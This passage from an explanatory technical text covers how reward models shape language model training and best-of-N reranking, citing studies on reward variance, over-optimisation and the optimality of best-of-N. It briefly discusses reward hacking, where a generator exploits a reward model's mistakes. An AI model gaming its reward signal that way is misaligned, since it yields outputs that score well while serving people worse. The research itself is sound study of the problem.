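Later experiments don't fit that prediction well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models gave poor results, as expected, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about the same result, close to the 60.3 that a simpler training method reached with the same preference data.

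Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this. They had started from a different language model than the one being trained, or had learned from preference data with different kinds of prompts. The team advises copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model rather than downloading the finished reward model, although downloading it seems to work for best-of-N.

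Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation for part of this difference. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, where each output $y$ has its own adjustable weight, one training step changes that weight in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(s(y) - \bar{s}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes $y$, $s(y)$ is its score and $\bar{s}$ is the generator's average score. An output has a large effect only if it is fairly likely and its score is far from the average. Suppose a reward model scores all the sensible continuations between 0.50 and 0.51, in exactly the right order, and gives gibberish −5. Its accuracy is perfect. But a generator that hardly ever writes gibberish would learn almost nothing from it, because the scores of everything it does write are nearly equal.

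Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the generator's own outputs. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. This holds at any accuracy, so a generator can improve more slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one. Because the variance depends on the generator, the best reward model for one generator can be a poor choice for another.

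An experiment tested this using ArmoRM, the reward model that scored 49.7% on StoryRMB, as a stand-in for human preferences. Five reward models were trained on ArmoRM's judgments. Another was made by compressing ArmoRM's own scores without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. The five trained models ordered only 59% to 66% of the generator's output pairs correctly, but with all scores on a common scale, their reward variance was three to six times as high as the perfectly accurate model's. In reinforcement learning, they improved the generator faster than that model did. Some also outperformed ArmoRM's original scores for the first couple of passes through the data.

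After one pass, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the team had designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because the generator began to exploit the trained reward models' mistakes.

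None of this applies to best-of-N, because squeezing the scores together doesn't change their order. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. In their experiment, though, the trained reward model with the highest accuracy on other models' outputs (76%) had the lowest accuracy on the generator's own (59%). A ranker chooses only among the generator's outputs, so a developer should measure accuracy on those. The storytelling test did so, which makes its 23.3% more relevant than a higher figure from texts the generator didn't write.

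### Picking from too many candidates

A ranker's highest-scoring candidate is usually worse than its score suggests. Some candidates score highly because they are good and others because the ranker has overrated them, and picking the highest score favours both kinds. In the normal model, quality still rises with every extra candidate, though by less than the scores imply. But if the ranker's worst mistakes are concentrated among its highest scores, quality can start to fall as candidates are added, a problem researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

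Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the storytelling ranker, so it gets the highest score in any set even though its quality is one standard deviation below average. For all other candidates, the normal model holds with $r = 0.37$.

| Candidates | Chance that the set contains a flawed one | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.55 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.19 |

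With 1,000 candidates, the user would be better off with a random one than with the ranker's pick. An accuracy test would almost certainly not detect this, because only 0.2% of random pairs include a flawed candidate.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied over-optimisation systematically in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller ones on its judgments, so they could measure the true reward of every choice cheaply. As they optimised harder against a small model, the gold reward first rose and then levelled off or fell. They measured the strength of optimisation by how far the distribution of chosen outputs had moved from the generator's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The usual value for best-of-N is

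$$K_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.4 for ten candidates and 8.0 for 8,192. The gold reward initially rose in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gain from $M$ comparisons can't exceed

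$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Either limit can bind. With little optimisation, the choice can't stray far enough from the generator to find excellent outputs. With little data, the ranker doesn't know which outputs are excellent. The data limit grows extremely slowly. Even with $p = 1$, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises it by only about 10%.

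The proof assumes that comparisons carry no information about responses that nobody compared. At most $2M$ responses appear in $M$ comparisons, so the ranker can do no better than find the best of those. Real rankers generalise to new texts, and the parameter $p$ accounts for this only roughly, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

Aouad and colleagues trained rankers on M comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with M between 600 and 300,000. They tested the rankers on new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each and recorded each ranker's gain at the best number of candidates. For the smallest ranker, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and only the larger rankers gave clear evidence for the square root. There is stronger evidence for sharply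 diminishing returns, which also appeared when the team made the labels noisy enough to change a third of them.

The storytelling system had a milder version of the problem. Nichols and colleagues tried to control the mood of stories by combining the ranker's score with a sentiment classifier's. People preferred stories produced with a low weight on sentiment to those produced with neither ranker nor classifier. Medium and high weights usually produced the right mood, but people mostly found these stories less engaging and less interesting than the unranked ones. Even at the highest weight, the text stayed generally coherent, because the classifier could only select from a few sentences the generator had already written.

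### When best-of-N is optimal

In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N is suboptimal in general. To reduce over-optimisation, they proposed a more complicated method that uses the same scores but penalises unlikely outputs. They assumed that the ranker's scores are close to a true numerical reward and judged methods by the average true reward.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that preference data contain only comparisons, so a true numerical reward may not exist. They measure the ranker by its pairwise error $\varepsilon$, the share of pairs of the generator's outputs that it puts in the wrong order. They measure the result by its win rate, the probability that the chosen output is better than a random one from the generator. If we leave out constants and logarithmic factors, best-of-N falls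 short of an ideal writer's win rate by at most

$$N\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_N$$

The first term is the loss caused by the ranker's mistakes. Best-of-N can make an output up to $N$ times as common as it was in the generator's own samples, so in the worst case the mistakes also become $N$ times as common. The second term measures how much of the ideal writer's work best-of-N cannot reproduce. It shrinks as $N$ grows, and it is zero if the ideal writer is never more than $N$ times as likely as the generator to produce any given output.

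A developer must therefore choose an N that balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block prove that with the right N, no other method that only samples and scores outputs can guarantee a better win rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about average reward, because win rate counts a terrible output and a slightly disappointing one as one loss each, while average reward also reflects how bad each loss was. Win rate is a sensible measure for the next line of a story but would be a poor one for medical advice.

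The guarantee is also too weak to explain why best-of-N helps the storytelling system. The ranker's pairwise error is about 38%, so with ten candidates the bound $N\varepsilon$ on the shortfall in win rate is 3.8, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1. The bound is useful only when the error is well below $1/N$, and no preference ranker discussed here has an error close to that low for ten candidates. The storytelling ranker helps anyway, presumably because its mistakes are spread over good and bad lines rather than concentrated among its top picks.

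To use a large N safely, Sriraman and Block suggest picking at random from a fixed top share of the candidates, such as the best-scoring tenth, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With a tenth, an output can become at most about ten times as common as it was without reranking, however many candidates the system samples, and the guarantee no longer gets worse as N grows.

In the example with the flawed candidates, picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 would select a flawed one about 1% of the time instead of 63%, and the expected gain would be about 0.63 instead of −0.19. Ordinary best-of-N with 100 candidates does slightly better, at 0.74, but only if the developer knows to stop at 100. The size of the top share also needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.
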